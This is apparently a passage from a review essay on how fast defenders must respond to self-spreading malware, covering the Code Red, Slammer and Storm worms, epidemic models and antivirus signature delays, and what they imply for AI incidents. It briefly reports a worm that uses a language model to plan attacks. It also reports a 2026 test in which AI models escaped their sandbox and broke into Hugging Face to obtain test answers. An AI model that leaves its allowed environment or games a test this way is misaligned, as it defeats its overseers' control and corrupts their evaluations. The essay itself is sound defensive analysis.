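# What defender response times against adaptive malware imply for AI incident response

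## What response time means and why the speed of spread sets the limit

Incident response means finding an attack on computer systems, stopping it and repairing the damage. Much of what defenders know about its timing comes from malware (software written to do harm), especially worms, which copy themselves from machine to machine without human help. Researchers have timed worm outbreaks since the early 2000s, and security companies keep similar records of break-ins by human intruders. These measurements matter again because AI models can now direct attacks. In June 2026, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) described a worm that uses a language model to work out a separate attack for each machine it encounters. A month later, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test.

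Response time is the time from the start of an attack until its spread or harm stops. It includes the time taken to detect the attack, decide what to do and act. Whether a given response time is short enough depends on the attack. Three hours is quick against a spy who spends months reading files, but far too slow against a worm that reaches most of its victims in two hours.

### One attack, stage by stage

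Suppose a software maker releases a patch for its web server on 1 March, and the first known attack on the flaw anywhere in the world comes on 6 March. At 02:00 on 10 March, an intruder takes control of a server at a company that has not installed the patch. A monitoring tool raises an alert at 09:00 on 12 March, and an analyst takes two hours to confirm that it is genuine and identify the affected machines. The analyst has no authority to disconnect the server because it takes customers' orders, and a director does not approve the disconnection until 14:00. By 14:20 the network team has disconnected the server and two others that the intruder had reached. The company installs the patch on 13 March and puts rebuilt servers back into service on 17 March.

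The response time in this case is 60 hours and 20 minutes, and for 55 of those hours nobody knew of the intruder. The disconnection at 14:20 is containment, because it stops the attack from reaching more machines or accounts, although the flaw remains. Removing the intruder and fixing the flaw is remediation. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi et al., 2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, makes similar distinctions. In the guide, eradication follows containment and includes deleting malware, disabling breached accounts and closing the flaws that the attacker used. Recovery then returns systems to normal work.

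The decision in the middle is easy to overlook because it involves no technology. The guide tells organisations to write down in advance who may disconnect or shut down equipment, and notes that leadership may reserve the decision to shut down critical services for itself. To shorten the wait, it suggests letting security software isolate machines automatically and authorising internet and cloud providers to contain certain attacks for their customers. Responders sometimes delay containment to watch the intruder and collect evidence, but Nelson and colleagues warn that this can be dangerous because the intruder may reach other systems in the meantime.

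The common measures each cover a different stretch of this sequence, so a figure for one cannot stand in for another.

| Measure | Clock starts | Clock stops | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to exploit | Software maker releases a patch | First known attack on the flaw | The time available for patching before attacks begin |
| Dwell time | Intruder enters a network | Someone detects the intruder | Detection |
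| Time to a signature | New malware appears | Security company releases a pattern that recognises it | Detection and analysis, at the security company |
| Reaction time | Worm infects a machine | A block takes effect | Detection, notification and containment |
| Patching time | Software maker releases a patch | Owners install it | Part of remediation |
| Response time | Attack starts | Spread or harm stops | Detection, analysis, decision and containment |

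*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a median dwell time of 14 days for the intrusions that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated in 2025. The median for espionage cases was 122 days. Victims found the first evidence in 52 per cent of cases. These organisations had trouble serious enough to bring in outside investigators, so the medians probably do not describe attacks in general.

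The average time to exploit fell from 32 days in 2021 and 2022 to five days in 2023, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*, and Kutscher puts the 2025 average at about minus seven days. A negative value means that attacks began before the patch existed, so faster patching could not have prevented those first attacks.

### How worms find machines, and two ways to block them

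A virus needs a user to do something, such as open an infected file, whereas a worm does not. Weaver, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *A Taxonomy of Computer Worms*, treat the boundary as blurred and class email attachments that a user must open as the slowest kind of worm. The timing depends on how the code starts running. A worm that needs a person to run it may sit idle for days, while one that attacks an always-on service starts as soon as it arrives.

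How a worm finds its targets matters as much. Many worms scan, trying network addresses at random or in order. Scanning is simple but easy to notice, because ordinary computers do not contact thousands of unfamiliar addresses. A worm can instead carry a list of victims that its author prepared, or read the addresses of other machines from the one it has just infected. The last method can be very fast, and each infected machine connects to only a few others that it might contact anyway, so the traffic may look normal.

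In *Internet Quarantine*, written in the early 2000s, Moore, Shannon and colleagues asked what could stop a fast worm. They ruled out patching as short-term relief because designing and testing a patch usually takes days. Containment looked more promising because recognising a worm is far easier than understanding the flaw it uses, so defenders could automate it. They compared two methods. Host isolation cuts off each machine known to be infected. Their version, address blacklisting, drops all traffic from that machine's address. This requires no knowledge of the worm, but defenders must update the blacklist with every new infection. Content filtering blocks all traffic that matches a signature, a pattern that security software uses to recognise known malware or a known attack. Somebody has to produce the signature first, but then one update is enough to block every copy of the worm.

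### The epidemic equation

The standard description of a worm's spread comes from the study of infectious disease:

di/dt = βi(1 − i)

Here i is the fraction of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected, t is time, and di/dt is the rate at which that fraction grows. The contact rate β is the number of machines that one infected machine finds and infects per hour at the start, when nearly all the others are still uninfected. 1 − i is the fraction of vulnerable machines not yet infected.

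Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, in *How to 0wn the Internet in Your Spare Time*, derive the equation in a few lines. Of N vulnerable machines, Ni are infected and attacking. Each would infect β others per hour if every target were healthy, but a fraction i of its targets already carry the worm, so it manages only β(1 − i). In a short time dt the number of new infections is therefore

N di = (Ni) × β(1 − i) dt

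and dividing both sides by N dt gives the equation. Its solution is

i(t) = e^(β(t − T)) / (1 + e^(β(t − T)))

where T is the moment at which the worm has infected half of the machines. The curve has the shape of a stretched S.

When Staniford and colleagues fitted this curve to the Code Red worm of July 2001, they found a contact rate of about 1.8 per hour. Take that rate, a population of 10,000 vulnerable machines and a single infected one at the start:

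| Hours since first infection | Machines infected | Added in the past hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | |
| 1 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 36 | 30 |
| 3 | 217 | 181 |
| 4 | 1,181 | 964 |
| 5 | 4,476 | 3,295 |
| 6 | 8,306 | 3,830 |
| 7 | 9,674 | 1,368 |
| 8 | 9,945 | 271 |

Suppose a content filter could halt the worm everywhere at once. Switching it on after two hours instead of one would let the worm infect 30 more machines, while switching it on after five hours instead of four would let it infect about 3,300 more. By the eighth hour, further delay makes little difference because few uninfected machines remain. Delay also does little harm in the early hours, but that is when the outbreak is hardest to notice. Six infected machines among 10,000 may not trigger an alarm, and by the time the traffic is obvious, the number of infected machines is doubling every 23 minutes.

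In the solution, β and time appear only as a product, so a worm that spreads ten times as fast leaves defenders a tenth of the time. In the example, defenders who want to keep infections below 1 per cent have two hours and 34 minutes from the first infection. If the worm spread at 18 infections per hour, they would have 15 minutes.

Host isolation has a stricter limit. If defenders cut off every machine R hours after its infection, each one infects about βR others in that time. For the outbreak to die out rather than keep growing, βR must be below one, so that each generation of infections is smaller than the last. R must therefore be shorter than 1/β, which is the average generation interval, the time from the infection of one machine to its infection of the next. At a contact rate (β) of 1.8 per hour, that is 33 minutes. In Moore and colleagues' simulation of a somewhat faster Code Red,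 where each machine found about three victims per hour, host isolation had to act within 20 minutes and content filtering within two hours.

The equation assumes that all machines are equally infectious and choose targets at random, that nobody patches or switches anything off during the outbreak, and that infected machines stay infected. It also describes only an average. When Moore and colleagues simulated 100 outbreaks of a worm like Code Red, the worm infected an average of 55 per cent of vulnerable machines within four hours, but in about one outbreak in twenty it infected more than 80 per cent. The difference comes from a few chance infections early on, and a defence built for the average outbreak would fail regularly.

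The equation does not apply to an intruder who copies nothing from machine to machine. The limit on response time is then the time from entry to harm, which has also shrunk. Often one criminal group breaks in and another steals data or demands a ransom. Kutscher reports that the median time before the first group handed over its access fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

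### Three ways an attack can change

Both blocking methods rely on copies of an attack resembling each other to some degree. This resemblance can fail in three different ways.

Polymorphic malware changes its form from copy to copy while its function stays the same. Weaver and colleagues expected worm-building kits to include code that scrambles or encrypts the worm for this purpose. This defeats signatures that match the worm's own code. Moore and colleagues point out that in the extreme case every infected machine would need its own signature, and content filtering would then work no better than host isolation. For their simulated Code Red, that would cut the time available from two hours to 20 minutes. All forms of the worm would still enter through the same flaw, so a single patch would stop them.

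A human author can also release a new version. The first version of Code Red, seen on 13 July 2001, infected few machines because a faulty random number generator made all its copies try the same sequences of addresses. A corrected version appeared on 19 July and reached almost every vulnerable server. Slapper's author added a new method of attack to the source code of an older worm, Scalper. Weaver and colleagues concluded from cases like this that a scanning worm could appear almost immediately after a flaw was published. New versions may require new signatures and patches. But all copies of one version attack in the same way, so defenders need a new analysis only when the author releases another version.

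The worm that Guan and colleagues built has no fixed method of attack. It examines each machine, uses a language model to plan a way in, and revises the plan when an attempt fails. Patching a flaw closes one path on the machines that have it, but the worm can try another. It adapts during the outbreak, at the speed of the model and without human help. Defenders could in principle still isolate infected machines without recognising the method, provided they can tell which machines are infected. The test network ran no active defences, so how well they could do this is unknown. The contact rate is also no longer constant, because the model takes far longer to break into some machines than others.

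Malware is adaptive when its method of attack changes in response to its targets or defenders, whether a human author or a model makes the change. Malware that is only polymorphic does not qualify.

### Three kinds of AI incident, and who can stop them

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes harm, through misuse or its own actions. Response time depends on who has the power to end the incident.

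Who can stop malware driven by a model depends on where the model runs. Guan and colleagues used an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, and their worm ran it on the graphics processors of the machines it had taken over. No company can switch such a model off. The owners of the infected machines have to remove every copy of the worm, because when some machines drop out, the surviving copies send their requests to other processors and can reinfect cleaned machines. Kutscher reports that two other malware families, PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL, query a language model while they run. If that model is on a provider's servers, the provider can cut the connection.

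The same situation arises more broadly whenever a customer uses a provider's hosted model to plan or carry out an attack. Every request passes through the provider's systems, so the provider can refuse requests, limit their number or close the account. That ends the model's help, but the attacker may move to an open-weight model, and anything already installed stays in the victim's network, where the victim has to contain it.

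The third kind is a developer's own model acting outside its limits. In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks (OpenAI, 2026). The test environment allowed them only to install software packages through an internal server. The models found an unknown flaw in that server, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get the solutions to the test. Two companies had the means to stop the attack. OpenAI controlled the models, and afterwards it deactivated the unreleased one and restricted access to it. Hugging Face controlled the systems under attack and, by OpenAI's account, had stopped the activity there and begun containment before the two companies' teams were in contact. SecurityBrief UK reported that Hugging Face closed the paths the intruder had used to run code, removed its foothold and rebuilt the affected machines.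 The models had also used four accounts on four other online services, and neither company could act for their owners.

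## Code Red and Slammer, 2001 to 2003: worms that spread faster than administrators could act

Code Red and Slammer exploited flaws in Microsoft server software for which the company had already released patches. David Moore and Colleen Shannon, researchers in San Diego, measured both outbreaks with various co-authors by recording the traffic that reached large blocks of unused internet addresses. Ordinary computers have little reason to contact an unused address, so a sudden rise in such traffic usually means a worm is scanning for targets. The group also simulated how fast a defence would have to act to stop such worms.

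### Code Red: fourteen hours to spread, weeks to patch

Moore and Shannon (2001), in *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)*, and Moore, Shannon and claffy, in *Code-Red*, reconstructed the outbreak in detail.

| Date in 2001 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The security company eEye publishes the flaw in Microsoft's web server |
| 12 July | The first, faulty version of the worm starts to spread |
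| 13 July | Two eEye researchers receive records of the attacks and work through the night to take the worm apart |
| 19 July, about 10:00 | The corrected version starts to spread |
| 19 July, 11:00 to 16:30 | Infections grow exponentially, peaking at more than 2,000 machines a minute |
| 20 July, 00:00 | The worm stops spreading, after infecting about 359,000 machines |
| 1 August | The worm starts again and infects about 275,000 machines by midnight |

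Microsoft's bulletin on the flaw, dated 18 June (Microsoft, 2001), told administrators to install the patch immediately. Moore, Shannon and claffy date the patch to 26 June. Administrators therefore had 31 or 23 days to install it before the main outbreak, depending on which date is right, and analysts had the worm's code for the last six of those days.

The July outbreak ended because the worm's author had programmed every copy to stop spreading at midnight and attack a White House website instead, not because defenders stopped it. During the day, some administrators blocked all web traffic, filtered out requests that matched the worm or cut off infected machines. They set up these blocks by hand, and Moore and colleagues judged that the blocks gave parts of the internet limited protection but did not halt the worm. One such block, a filter on a campus router, cut off the researchers' main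 monitor at 16:30, six and a half hours into the outbreak and at about the time infections peaked.

Restarting an infected machine removed the worm, which existed only in memory, but left the machine vulnerable. So many infected machines were probing for targets that many restarted machines were reinfected while their owners were installing the patch. To prevent this, owners needed to disconnect their machines first.

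Each day from 24 July to 28 August, Moore and colleagues contacted 10,000 randomly chosen addresses from those infected on 19 July to see whether the machines had been patched. In the last week of July the number of patched machines grew by only 1.5 per cent a day, although the national news was predicting the worm's return. After the worm returned, the patched share rose from 32 to 64 per cent. Most machines had the patch sixteen days after the outbreak, but thousands still lacked it after six weeks. On 14 August the patched share was 66 per cent in the United Kingdom, 60 per cent in the United States and 13 per cent in China.

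Some owners probably did not know they had anything to patch. The number of infected machines rose at about eight each morning, local time, and fell as people went home. Working web servers run all night, so the researchers suspected that many of these machines were office computers running a web server without their users' knowledge. Those users would not have realized that a warning to web server administrators applied to them.

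Many internet providers change a machine's address from time to time, so one infected machine can be counted several times. In the first half of August the researchers saw two million infected addresses, but never more than 143,000 active in the same ten minutes. The count of 359,000 is more reliable because it covers a single day. The patching figures are rougher because many of the surveyed addresses did not answer.

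### Slammer: ten minutes

Slammer exploited a flaw in SQL Server, Microsoft's database software. Microsoft (2002) published a bulletin and a fix for the flaw on 24 July 2002, six months before the worm appeared. Redmond Channel Partner's *SQL Slammer Hits Web Hard* (2003) lists two later releases that included the fix: a combined patch in October and a service pack on 17 January 2003, eight days before the outbreak.

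Slammer began spreading shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday, 25 January 2003. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute. Code Red had taken about 37 minutes to double. After three minutes, machines infected with Slammer were sending more than 55 million probes a second in total, and the worm's growth slowed because parts of the network had no capacity left. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that it infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. The researchers counted about 75,000 infected machines and thought the true number was higher.

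Slammer spread quickly because the whole worm fitted into one 404-byte packet, which could infect a server without any reply. A Code Red copy had to open a connection to each address and wait for an answer, so it sent only about 11 probes a second, while Slammer copies averaged about 4,000.

Administrators reacted quickly by the standards of the time. Within an hour, many sites were blocking traffic to port 1434, which the worm used, and internet providers blocked it too. The conditions for filtering were nearly ideal, because the worm's packets were easy to recognise and few important services used that port. If the worm had spread through the port that carries ordinary web traffic, blocking that port would also have cut off legitimate visitors. Even so, the first filters came long after the worm had infected almost every vulnerable machine, so they relieved the congestion without limiting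 the spread.

Slammer was also easy to detect because it never stopped sending packets. Moore and colleagues point out that if it had stopped after ten minutes, defenders would probably have needed hours or days just to identify the attack, and might never have found many of the infected machines.

Slammer contained no destructive code, but its traffic did damage. *Information Security* (Dacey, 2003), testimony to the US Congress from its audit office, mentions cancelled flights, failed cash machines and an emergency call centre that had to shut down. The worm also disrupted two important systems at a nuclear power plant and, according to press reports, infected some of Microsoft's own machines.

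When a worm spreads in only ten minutes, people can make a difference only before it starts. Dacey's account of a later worm, Blaster, suggests that they sometimes do. Microsoft patched the flaw on 16 July 2003, and on 28 July the US government told federal agencies to report their progress in installing the patch. Blaster arrived on 11 August and reportedly infected more than 120,000 computers in 36 hours. Many agencies reported that they had patched every system and recorded few Blaster infections. These were the agencies' own reports, however, and a week later another worm that used the same flaw still reached parts of the Departments of Defense and Veterans Affairs.

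### How fast a defence would have to be

In *Internet Quarantine* (2003), Moore and colleagues simulated an automatic defence and varied its reaction time, its containment strategy (host isolation or content filtering), and which networks deployed it. They began with the ideal case in which every machine deployed it.

The simulated internet had 2^32 addresses, about 4.3 billion, of which 360,000 belonged to vulnerable machines. Each infected machine probed ten random addresses a second and infected any vulnerable machine it reached. After the worm infected a machine, there was a delay of R, the reaction time, before all uninfected machines began blocking either that machine or the worm's signature.

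The researchers ran each case at least 100 times and checked the network after 24 hours, which they estimated was the shortest time in which specialists could prepare and distribute a clean-up. They called a defence completely effective if, with 95 per cent certainty, it kept infections to 1 per cent of vulnerable machines. The table also gives limits for a looser target of 10 per cent. Some of these limits come from slides on the same work published by CAIDA, Moore and Shannon's internet measurement group in San Diego.

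| Probes per second | Infections allowed | Host isolation must act within | Content filtering must act within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (like Code Red) | 1% | 20 minutes | 2 hours |
| 10 (like Code Red) | 10% | 25 minutes | 3 hours |
| 100 | 10% | 3 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 1,000 | 10% | about 15 seconds | 2 minutes |

The paper gives no isolation limit for 1,000 probes a second, so the 15 seconds in the table is the 25-minute limit divided by 100. The paper also gives the 18 minutes for 10 per cent of machines in one passage and for 1 per cent in another. Ten per cent is more likely correct, because a worm that probes ten times as fast should cut the three hours to a tenth.

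### Where the 20 minutes comes from

The isolation limit is 1/β, so it follows from the worm's contact rate. A random probe reaches a vulnerable machine with probability 360,000 / 2^32, or about one in 11,930. At ten probes a second,

β = 10 × 360,000 / 2^32 ≈ 0.00084 per second

which is about three victims an hour. The limit is therefore 1,193 seconds, just under 20 minutes. Zou, Gong and Towsley (2003), in *Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis under Dynamic Quarantine Defense*, state the same condition as a theorem from epidemiology: a major outbreak occurs only if the number of vulnerable machines exceeds the removal rate divided by the rate of infection per pair of machines.

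Just past the limit, isolation still prevents some infections. Moore and colleagues write that any reaction slower than 20 minutes would eventually let the worm infect every vulnerable machine, but their own assumptions imply fewer. Each infected machine finds at most about βR victims before the block, so the final infected fraction z satisfies

z = 1 − e^(−βRz)

because a machine escapes only if none of the probes from infected machines happens to reach it. With a reaction time of 25 minutes, z is about 38 per cent. With an hour it is 94 per cent.

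Content filtering has more time because it only has to act before the worm has infected 1 per cent of machines (3,600). Starting from one machine, an average outbreak reaches that number in ln(3,600)/β, or about 2 hours and 43 minutes. The simulated limit of two hours is shorter mainly because the defence also had to stop outbreaks that grew unusually fast by chance.

For Slammer, with 4,000 probes a second and 75,000 vulnerable machines, the sum is

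β = 4,000 × 75,000 / 2^32 ≈ 0.07 per second

An infected machine therefore took about 14 seconds to find its next victim, and the worm needed about 95 seconds to infect 1 per cent of vulnerable machines. Moore and colleagues estimated from the traffic that each copy initially infected about seven machines a minute, or one every nine seconds. At that rate, the worm reached 1 per cent in just under a minute. Their rate may be higher because the count of 75,000 machines was a minimum. Defenders would thus have had 9 to 14 seconds to isolate an infected host, and between one minute and a minute and a half to start filtering content. A filter installed by hand after an hour was at least 40 times too slow.

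### Why partial deployment fails

All these limits assume that every machine on the internet takes part. For a more realistic test, Moore and colleagues used a routing table from the day of the Code Red outbreak to match the worm's actual victims to the 11,582 separately run networks it listed. They then switched on content filtering in only some of the networks.

Containment depended heavily on which networks filtered traffic. A company or university that filters at its border can block the worm only in traffic to and from itself. When three quarters of these customer networks filtered, with a reaction time of two hours, a worm like Code Red still infected more than a quarter of vulnerable machines. Large internet providers also carry traffic between other networks, and the ten largest could block almost 90 per cent of the paths between vulnerable machines. Filtering by the 40 largest kept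 infections below 5 per cent.

This defence also failed against faster worms. When the 100 largest providers filtered traffic, a worm that sent 100 probes a second still infected at least 18 per cent of vulnerable machines within 24 hours, even if the filters reacted in less than a second. The providers blocked 99.7 per cent of paths between networks but only 98.9 per cent of paths between individual machines, and the worm spread along the rest.

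By a rough calculation, each copy of this worm would find a new victim about every two minutes without filters. Even if only 1.1 per cent of paths stay open, it finds one about every three hours, so infections can still double some eleven times in a day. The open paths are also unevenly distributed. Many presumably connect machines inside the same network, where traffic does not pass through border filters, so the worm can spread through a large network much faster than the average suggests. Reacting sooner cannot help here, because the filters are already on and the worm is using paths they don't cover. Filtering by the 100 largest providers could hold infections to 1 per cent only if the worm sent no more than 30 probes a second. If half of the customer networks filtered instead, the limit was two probes a second, and Code Red sent about 11.

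### What polymorphism would change

Moore and colleagues mention polymorphic worms only in a footnote and do not simulate them, but the design of their model explains why filtering would lose its advantage against such worms. If each copy needs its own signature, a warning about one infected machine lets defenders block only that machine's traffic, so they have to catch each copy separately before it finds another victim.

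Against a worm that sends 100 probes a second, the limit would fall from 18 minutes to 3, the same sixfold cut as for Code Red. This is the extreme case; a worm with only a few forms would require only a few signatures, and the limit would lie in between. The isolation limit does not change.

The footnote also does not cover how long it takes to produce a signature, which the model includes in R. Researchers later measured this delay for email worms.

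### What the simulation leaves out

Detection is the largest omission. The researchers chose the reaction time as an input, and another of CAIDA's slides lists detection methods as outside the scope of the work. For content filtering, reaction time is measured from the first infection, which defenders are unlikely to notice. The monitors that recorded Slammer covered about one in 16,000 internet addresses, and their data could not be used to find its starting point. The 20 minutes and two hours are therefore upper limits for an ideal system, and do not show whether anyone could build one.

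The simulated Code Red was also faster than the real one. The real worm's doubling time of 37 minutes implies that each infected machine found a new victim about every 53 minutes, while the contact rate that Staniford and colleagues fitted gives 33 minutes. Isolation might therefore have worked against it with a reaction time of half an hour or somewhat more. The model leaves out network congestion. Slammer's own traffic slowed its growth after the first few minutes, but by then it was too late for a useful response.

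False alarms are missing too. A system that isolates machines within seconds has to act on suspicion, so it will sometimes cut off healthy ones. Zou and colleagues propose isolating every suspicious machine but releasing it automatically after a short time T, even if nobody has inspected it. If the system takes D seconds on average to flag a machine, that machine spends a share T/(T + D) of its time in isolation. Suppose T is 60 seconds, and the system flags an infected machine after 20 seconds on average and a healthy one about once an hour. Infected machines are then offline 75 per cent of the time and healthy ones less than 2 per cent. The worm spreads at about a quarter of its former speed, which delays the outbreak but may not stop it. The formula holds only if the outbreak changes little within one isolation period, so it does not fit a worm that doubles in 8.5 seconds.

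Defenders can also slow a worm by limiting how many unfamiliar addresses a machine may contact in a given time. Moore and colleagues cite research in which applying such limits everywhere slowed a worm by up to a factor of ten without much disturbing ordinary traffic. For Slammer, that would have extended the isolation limit from about 14 seconds to a little over two minutes, which is still too little time for an administrator to act at half past five in the morning.

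Porras, Briesemeister and colleagues combined this kind of limit with automatic warnings in *A Hybrid Quarantine Defense*. Each network's gateway dropped connections once a machine had tried to contact more than ten others in one time step, and it shared alerts with a chosen group of other gateways. When a gateway had collected enough alerts, it started filtering. In simulation, the limits slowed fast worms enough for the warnings to get ahead of them, and the combination worked substantially better than either method alone. However, the simulated network had only 1,000 vulnerable machines, and the limits applied only to traffic leaving a local network, so a worm that got inside one could infect every machine there without being slowed.

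## Email worms and polymorphic malware, 2004 to 2008: how long virus signatures took

A content filter against a worm like Code Red had to be working within two hours, and it couldn't work without a signature. In 2004, most antivirus companies took more than two hours to release a signature. That year's big outbreaks, Mydoom, Bagle and Netsky, spread by email. Most copies did nothing until a recipient opened an attachment, which gave antivirus companies at least a chance to respond during the outbreak.

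### Hours to a signature

AV-Test, a testing group in Magdeburg, Germany, measured how long antivirus companies took to release updates against new malware. The group checked 24 vendors for updates every five minutes and compared the updates with newly spreading malware, according to *Antivirus outbreak response testing and impact* by its manager, Andreas Marx. Datamation, a trade publication, printed early results for 23 products and four viruses: Mydoom.A, Bagle.A, Bagle.B and Dumaru.Y. Response time was measured from when the email security firm MessageLabs first saw a virus anywhere in the world to when the public could download a working update.

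AV-Test later released results for January to September 2004, which BitDefender (2004), one of the vendors, listed on its website. The Latvian antivirus specialist Valdis Shkesters (2005) reported the results for the 16 largest outbreaks of 2005 in *test this*. The table gives each product's average over all outbreaks in the period.

| Period | Outbreaks | Fastest product | Median product | Slowest product |
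|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2004 | 4 | 6 h 51 min | 12 h 17 min | 29 h 45 min |
| January to September 2004 | 45 | under 4 hours | 8 to 10 hours | 14 to 16 hours |
| 2005 | 16 | under 2 hours | 4 to 6 hours | 18 to 20 hours |

Part of the improvement between the first two rows probably comes from a change in when timing started. According to a forum summary by Tweakie (2004), *New proactive/response time test published*, the second test started timing only when the first scanner detected the worm, which leaves out the time the quickest vendor needed. The early averages also include some odd scores, such as zero hours for a product that recognised a virus without an update and 35 hours for one that still had no signature for Bagle.B after three days.

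A single vendor's speed varied more than its average shows. In *getting rid of outbreaks and spam* (2004), Phil Randal, a network engineer at Herefordshire Council in England, posted the signature release times for Mydoom.A. The free scanner ClamAV was first, at 20:23 GMT on 26 January, and Ikarus was last, at 08:35 the next morning. BitDefender, which had the best average for January to September, released its signature at 04:00 on 27 January. The council received its first copy of the worm at 00:20 that morning, when ten of the 24 products still had no public signature. It ran ClamAV, which caught the copy.

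### From a finished signature to a protected machine

Writing the signature was only part of the delay. On Randal's list, McAfee had a test signature for Mydoom.A at 21:20 but did not release the public one until 04:00, six hours and 40 minutes later. Customers could have downloaded the test version by hand, but few would have known to do so.

Outside major outbreaks, vendors held finished signatures until the next scheduled release. In *Why Is Symantec So Slow with Updates?*, Larry Seltzer (2005) reported that Symantec still updated most customers once a week unless an outbreak was serious enough for an extra release. On a weekly schedule, a signature finished at a random moment waits three and a half days on average. Symantec was by then producing test signatures as often as every 30 minutes, so its analysts were working much faster than the weekly updates suggested. According to Datamation,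 Kaspersky had moved to a release every three hours.

AV-Test measured response times only up to the release of an update, but Marx also found problems after release. Some updates did not reach all of a vendor's download servers promptly, and some servers were unreachable. A first signature could also be incomplete. Many worms install a second malicious program, and a scanner that recognises only the worm may leave the other program running. According to Tweakie, only seven of the 24 vendors always covered both programs within a short time.

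Vendors had reason to hesitate before releasing a signature, since a faulty one could flag legitimate programs as viruses. eWeek's *Time for the Anti-virus Business to Talk Testing* describes a McAfee update that did this to several widely used programs, and asks how Kaspersky, which by then updated hourly, could test its signatures at all.

### Storm: a new copy every minute

The makers of the Storm worm, which appeared at the end of December 2006, repacked it so often that even a signature released within two hours came too late. A packer compresses or encrypts a program and adds a short piece of code that restores the original when the program runs.

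Older polymorphic viruses carried the code that changed them, but Storm's makers kept this code on a server, which gave later visitors an altered copy. Virus Bulletin's *Exploring the evolutionary patterns of Tibs-packed executables* (2007) calls this server-based polymorphism. It also keeps the altering program out of the hands of analysts who capture the malware, so they cannot work out from the sample what the next copies will look like.

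Storm spread only by email, with an attachment or a link to a malicious website. Holz, Steiner and colleagues (2008), in *Measurements and Mitigation of Peer-to-Peer-based Botnets*, downloaded it repeatedly from one server and found that the file's size and checksum changed every minute. The code that the website used to attack visitors' browsers changed just as often. Others recorded different rates. A reader of SANS Internet Storm Center's *Storm of the Day (Welcome Member)* (2007) saw a change every 30 minutes that August. Dark Reading's *Storm Darkens Christmas, Takes Aim at New Year's* reports that the security company Prevx counted 166 repacked versions in ten hours, or one every 3.6 minutes. Commtouch, another security company, told eWeek that it had blocked more than 5,000 variants in the first four days of one wave, about one every 70 seconds.

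Suppose an antivirus company writes a signature that matches exactly one copy. By the time it ships, the server has issued this many newer ones:

| Server changes the copy every | Signature takes 2 hours | Signature takes 5 hours | Signature takes 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 4 | 10 | 24 |
| 3.6 minutes | 33 | 83 | 200 |
| 1 minute | 120 | 300 | 720 |

Anyone who clicks on the link receives the newest copy, so the signature protects only people who still have the old file, for instance as an unopened attachment. Cutting the delay from twelve hours to two doesn't help new visitors. To protect them, the company would have to release a signature before the server changes the file again, which at Storm's highest rate means in under a minute.

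Antivirus companies therefore looked for features that the copies shared, such as traces of the packer. If a feature stays the same for L hours and its signature takes D hours to release, the signature works for a fraction 1 − D/L of that period, or for none of it if D is longer than L. The SANS analyst expected new Storm signatures to remain useful for a couple of days, until the next real change. If L is 48 hours, a signature released after five hours covers 90 per cent of the period, and one released after twelve hours covers 75 per cent. Actual protection was probably lower, because Storm's operators sent emails in short bursts. Computerwoche's *RSA* reports that a variant had often stopped circulating by the time its signature came out.

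On 21 August 2007, 14 of 32 scanners flagged a fresh copy of the Storm worm, several of them under labels such as "suspicious" that indicate a general rule rather than a signature for that file. Kaspersky, the fastest company in 2005, missed it, though the SANS analyst noted that the scanning service might have switched off some products' general rules. Many of the other scanners that missed it added signatures later that day, according to The Register's *Storm Worm of a thousand faces* (2007).

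Storm's makers also slowed analysts down. The program did not run properly inside VMware, which analysts use to study malware safely, so they had to set up a physical machine. Anyone who downloaded it too often or probed infected machines risked days of retaliatory attack traffic. All this only disguised the same program, whereas malware rebuilt with a language model's help can also change the underlying program.

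### Weeks for malware that caused no outbreak

Oberheide, Cooke and Jahanian, in *CloudAV*, studied more ordinary malware than the outbreaks AV-Test timed, which the whole industry was watching. They took 7,220 samples that decoy machines, spam traps and similar tools had collected between November 2006 and November 2007, and scanned them with ten antivirus products, all using signatures from the day after the collection ended.

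| Samples collected within the last | Detected by one product, on average | Detected by at least one of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 52% | 88% |
| Week | 60% | 94% |
| Month | 63% | 95% |
| 3 months | 74% | 97% |
| Year | 82% | 98% |

The products differed widely. On samples from the last week the best two detected about 79 per cent and the worst 40 per cent.

To measure the delay, Oberheide and colleagues tested the samples against a year of McAfee's archived weekly signatures. McAfee eventually detected 5,147 of them, after an average of 48 days. The paper's abstract presents this figure as the delay for antivirus products in general, but it comes from one company whose detection rate for recent samples was a little below average. The 48-day average also leaves out the 2,073 samples, 29 per cent of the total, that McAfee had not detected by the end, and including them would raise it.

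The 48 days and AV-Test's few hours are consistent because antivirus companies respond faster to large outbreaks. A large outbreak sends thousands of copies to every company within hours, and the companies drop other work to deal with it. A program that infects a few hundred machines may reach an analyst late or not at all. An attacker who keeps infections low therefore gets weeks before antivirus software detects the program, compared with an evening for Mydoom's author.

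Running several products side by side reduces the gap but causes more false alarms. Oberheide and colleagues collected 12 harmless files, including printer drivers, that at least one product had wrongly flagged. Requiring four products to agree before flagging a file cleared all 12 but lowered detection over the whole year from 97.7 to 93.9 per cent.

### Letting machines write the signatures

If people need hours to write a signature, an obvious remedy is to automate the work. Jeffrey Kephart and William Arnold published the first method for doing so in 1994, in research at IBM that fed into the company's "digital immune system". According to *Vigilante* (Costa, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2008), the system let a virus infect decoy programs, compared the infected copies and took the bytes they had in common as candidate signatures. It then discarded candidates that were likely to occur in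 harmless programs.

Kim and Karp (2004), in *Autograph*, applied a similar idea to worms on a network. Their system works in three steps:

1. It watches for outside machines that try to reach many addresses where nothing answers, and treats all traffic from those machines as suspicious.
2. Every ten minutes or so, it checks whether enough suspicious traffic has arrived for any one service.
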